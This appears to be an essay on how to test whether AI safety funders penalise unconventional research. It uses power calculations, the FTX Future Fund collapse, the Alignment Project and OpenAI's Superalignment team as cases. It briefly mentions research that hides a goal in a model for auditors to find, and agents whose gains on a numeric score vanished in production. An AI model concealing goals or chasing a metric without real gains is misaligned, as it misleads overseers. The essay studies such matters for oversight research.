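Suppose a funder accepts 20% of conventional proposals but only 10% of equally good unconventional ones. A small study could easily miss the difference. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. If the two funding rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about this many proposals:

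7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error rate. For rates of 20% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 200 proposals in each group. Other rates give very different answers:

| Conventional proposals funded | Unconventional proposals funded | Proposals needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | about 70 |
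| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 20% | 15% | about 900 |
| 8% | 4% | about 550 |

The last row is closest to the Alignment Project, which funded about 7.5% of its applicants. A study would need about 1,100 applications, half of them unconventional, to detect reliably that the programme had halved unconventional applicants' chances. With only 50 proposals in each group, a study would miss a fall from 20% to 10% about seven times in ten, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that there was none. Scores contain more information than yes-or-no decisions, so the experiment with two versions of each proposal can be smaller.

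These calculations assume that every decision is independent. But if one grantmaker dislikes theory, all the theory proposals that person judges will do badly for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of decisions each person makes and *r* is the correlation between decisions by the same person. Suppose ten grantmakers each judge 20 of the 200 unconventional proposals, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is then 2.9, so the 200 decisions provide about as much information as 69 independent ones.

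Shared advice makes this worse, because the ten grantmakers' decisions then also resemble one another. If all ten follow one adviser, a study of their decisions mostly measures that adviser's taste, however many proposals it includes. Counting funders can likewise overstate the number of independent decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* names sixteen supporting organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and several government bodies, but applicants went through a single selection process.

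### Missing applicants and familiar reviewers

Researchers with unusual ideas may never apply for funding if they expect rejection. Suppose 100 people have such ideas, but only the 20 with the strongest records apply, and the funder accepts 4. If conventional proposals also succeed 20% of the time, the funder's files show no penalty for unusual ideas. The files also leave out the 80 people who didn't apply because of the funder's reputation.

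Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, proposed an experiment that could reveal this effect at the NIH. The agency would tell a random group of grant holders that their next application should contain no preliminary results, then see whether they planned bolder research than other grant holders did. An AI safety funder could tell a random half of a training programme's graduates that it would welcome ideas outside the usual directions. In a small field, however, the graduates would talk to each other, and the other half would soon hear of the offer.

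The evaluators in any such study would also be among its subjects. Many would be applying to the same funders as the people whose work they were judging, and some would know or compete with them. Removing names would not always help, because a specialist can often guess who wrote a proposal. Evaluators who know the study is about bias against unusual ideas may score those ideas more generously than usual. If the researchers ask leading experts which proposals were good, they are relying on the same expert judgment the study is meant to test.

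Recruiting some evaluators from neighbouring fields would help a little in testing the claim. Boudreau and colleagues calculated that if only the evaluators closest to each topic had scored the proposals, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking of 150. A similar shift in AI safety would show that the choice of evaluators affects the rankings, but not which evaluators were right.

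### No agreed measure of success

Boudreau and colleagues point out that even in medicine, it is hard to judge a proposal's quality after someone has carried out the research. It is harder in alignment, where much of the work is for AI systems that do not exist yet. A method might look useless for ten years and then prevent a disaster, or it might work on every current model and fail on the first one capable enough to do serious damage.

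Anthropic says that most of today's alignment research is not "outcome-gradable", meaning that no test result settles whether it succeeded. One exception is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Researchers measure the share of the performance gap they recover:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − weak teacher's score)

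The student's best possible score is what it achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student's best possible score is 80%, and the student reaches 70% with a given method, that method has recovered half the gap. A funder could use this measure to compare rejected and accepted ideas for the same task. But a good result may not mean safer AI. The Decoder reported that the gains from one very successful attempt vanished in production.

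Researchers have hidden a goal in a model and asked others to find it without telling them what it was. A team could also test the statistician's method similarly, by planting 100 flaws in a model and checking whether the method gives an estimate close to 100. This would show whether the method works on planted flaws, though these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Most agent foundations research has no such test, and citations would again depend on the expert opinions whose bias is in question. A study could therefore find that reviewers penalise novelty and that the penalised projects end, without showing that the field lost anything useful.

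### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sudden changes in funding can serve as natural experiments. The Future Fund gave more than 100 outside "regrantors" their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and screened their choices mainly for possible harm. Beckstead and colleagues would not otherwise have known about most of the projects the regrantors chose, but would probably have been happy to fund about 80% of them, by value, on their own judgment. These grantmakers therefore seem to have missed projects more often through not hearing of them than through disliking them, which points to neglect. However, they had chosen regrantors who shared their values.

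FTX collapsed in November 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's staff resigned and wrote that it would be unable to honour many of its promised grants. If the critics are right, unconventional projects should have closed more often than conventional ones, because the remaining funders would have rescued projects they already liked.

The fund published lists of its grants, so researchers could classify the projects and find out what became of them. But by June 2022 it had made only 76 AI grants, 60 of them through regrantors. If researchers used the regrantors' choices as a rough stand-in for unconventional work, the survival rates of those 60 projects and the other 16 would have to differ by about 40 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many regrants across all subjects were also small sums for training or a summer's research, so a project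 that ended had not necessarily failed to find more money.

Other things changed at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT that month, which brought the field new attention and money. Open Philanthropy also invited affected grantees to apply to it. Its decisions on those applications would be a better test than the collapse itself, because the applicants had all lost the same funder and applied to the same new one.

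The Future Fund left an experiment unfinished. It had partly randomised who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, and it planned to review the programme that autumn. Anyone who still has the records could check whether people with budgets chose more unusual projects than people who could only recommend grants.

### The arrival of government funders

Governments began to spend heavily on AI safety in 2023. If existing funders had been suppressing sound unconventional proposals, governments should have received good applications that those funders had already rejected, whereas if the main problem was neglect, they should have received ideas that nobody had submitted before.

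The Alignment Project offers the best chance to check. It looked for researchers who had never considered alignment and attracted applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Two of the winners, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. The UK AI Security Institute did not report in its announcement how many winners had failed to get money elsewhere, but it could ask them. The Future Fund's staff considered adding questions to their form about applicants' other funding applications.

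A rise in unusual projects after 2023 would not prove that the earlier funders had been too conservative. Public interest in AI was growing quickly, and some economists would have turned to alignment whoever was paying. The Alignment Project also takes money from AI companies and private donors that were already supporting the field, so its judges may share those funders' preferences. More rounds would help show whether it funds different work from other programmes. The institute announced a second round, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

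### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and reassigned about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

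Managers made these decisions, not a panel of the field's experts, and the team's work was fairly conventional within alignment, so the episode provides little evidence about premise 2. It is more useful for testing premise 4, because the work should have stopped if researchers had no second route.

Some of the work moved elsewhere instead. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, joined Anthropic that month to work on what Fortune (2024) described as almost the same subjects, including weak-to-strong supervision, on which the OpenAI team had published a paper in December 2023. OpenAI said its other research teams would absorb Superalignment's work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the number of OpenAI staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about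 16. He said some who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

Leike was well known, so his move does not show that a junior colleague with a stranger idea could have done the same. Researchers could list the team's unfinished projects and check which ones anyone continued, but the sample would be tiny. Outsiders may also have lost a source of funding when the team ended. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* had offered $10 million, partly from Eric Schmidt, and did not require experience in alignment.

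Several other changes could explain what happened to the projects. OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman six months earlier, and the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had stopped working there after voting for the dismissal. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then emphasised testing models under development over theoretical work for future ones. OpenAI had also made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and these may have affected what people said at the time. Altman later said the company was changing its exit paperwork.

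### What funders could release

Most of these tests require the rejected applications, each reviewer's scores, the final decisions and a record of any cases in which staff overruled the reviewers. The Swiss National Science Foundation has released reviewers' individual votes on unfunded proposals in part of one competition. Wang reports that 53 of the 239 proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line, a disagreement that a list of winners would not show. The Swiss data do not include what happened to the projects afterwards, but a funder could add this by contacting the applicants.

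Azoulay wants similar access to the NIH's unfunded applications, partly to see which scientists asked for a renewal and were refused. Without such access, researchers in AI safety would also have to infer rejections from the lack of a grant.

Funders have good reasons not to publish everything. Rejected applicants may not want competitors to read their ideas, and removing names offers little protection when only a few people work on a subject. A funder could instead let outside researchers study the files in confidence and publish only totals. It could also ask applicants for permission on the form, although those who refuse may differ from those who agree.

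A funder could learn more by randomising part of its review process. One of Azoulay's proposals is to have randomly chosen panels use quadratic voting, in which a reviewer spends *n*² credits to give a proposal *n* votes. A reviewer with 25 credits could give one vote each to 25 proposals or five votes to a single favourite. The funder would see whether these panels chose riskier projects than ordinary panels did. Azoulay expects this experiment to be cheap and give immediate results.

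### Could AI agents try the rejected ideas?

AI agents may soon make it cheap to test some proposals that reviewers turn down. In one experiment, two Anthropic researchers spent seven days trying existing methods of weak-to-strong supervision and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, now an older model, then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. The agents' 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000.

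At that price, it would cost about $1.5 million to spend 100 hours of agent time on each of the 700 or so applications that the Alignment Project rejected at the first stage. The programme awarded about £27 million in grants. A funder could start with a random sample of the rejected ideas and include some accepted ones for comparison, without telling whoever checks the results which ideas had been rejected.

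However, the agents had a numerical score to improve, and most alignment proposals don't provide one. The agents' gains also vanished in production, so a funder would need to retest promising results under different conditions. If an agent fails, the idea may be poor or the agent may have carried it out badly. Trials by agents would suit the statistician's method, which they could test on planted flaws within days. They would be much less useful for a theory that needs years of development before it yields a testable prediction.
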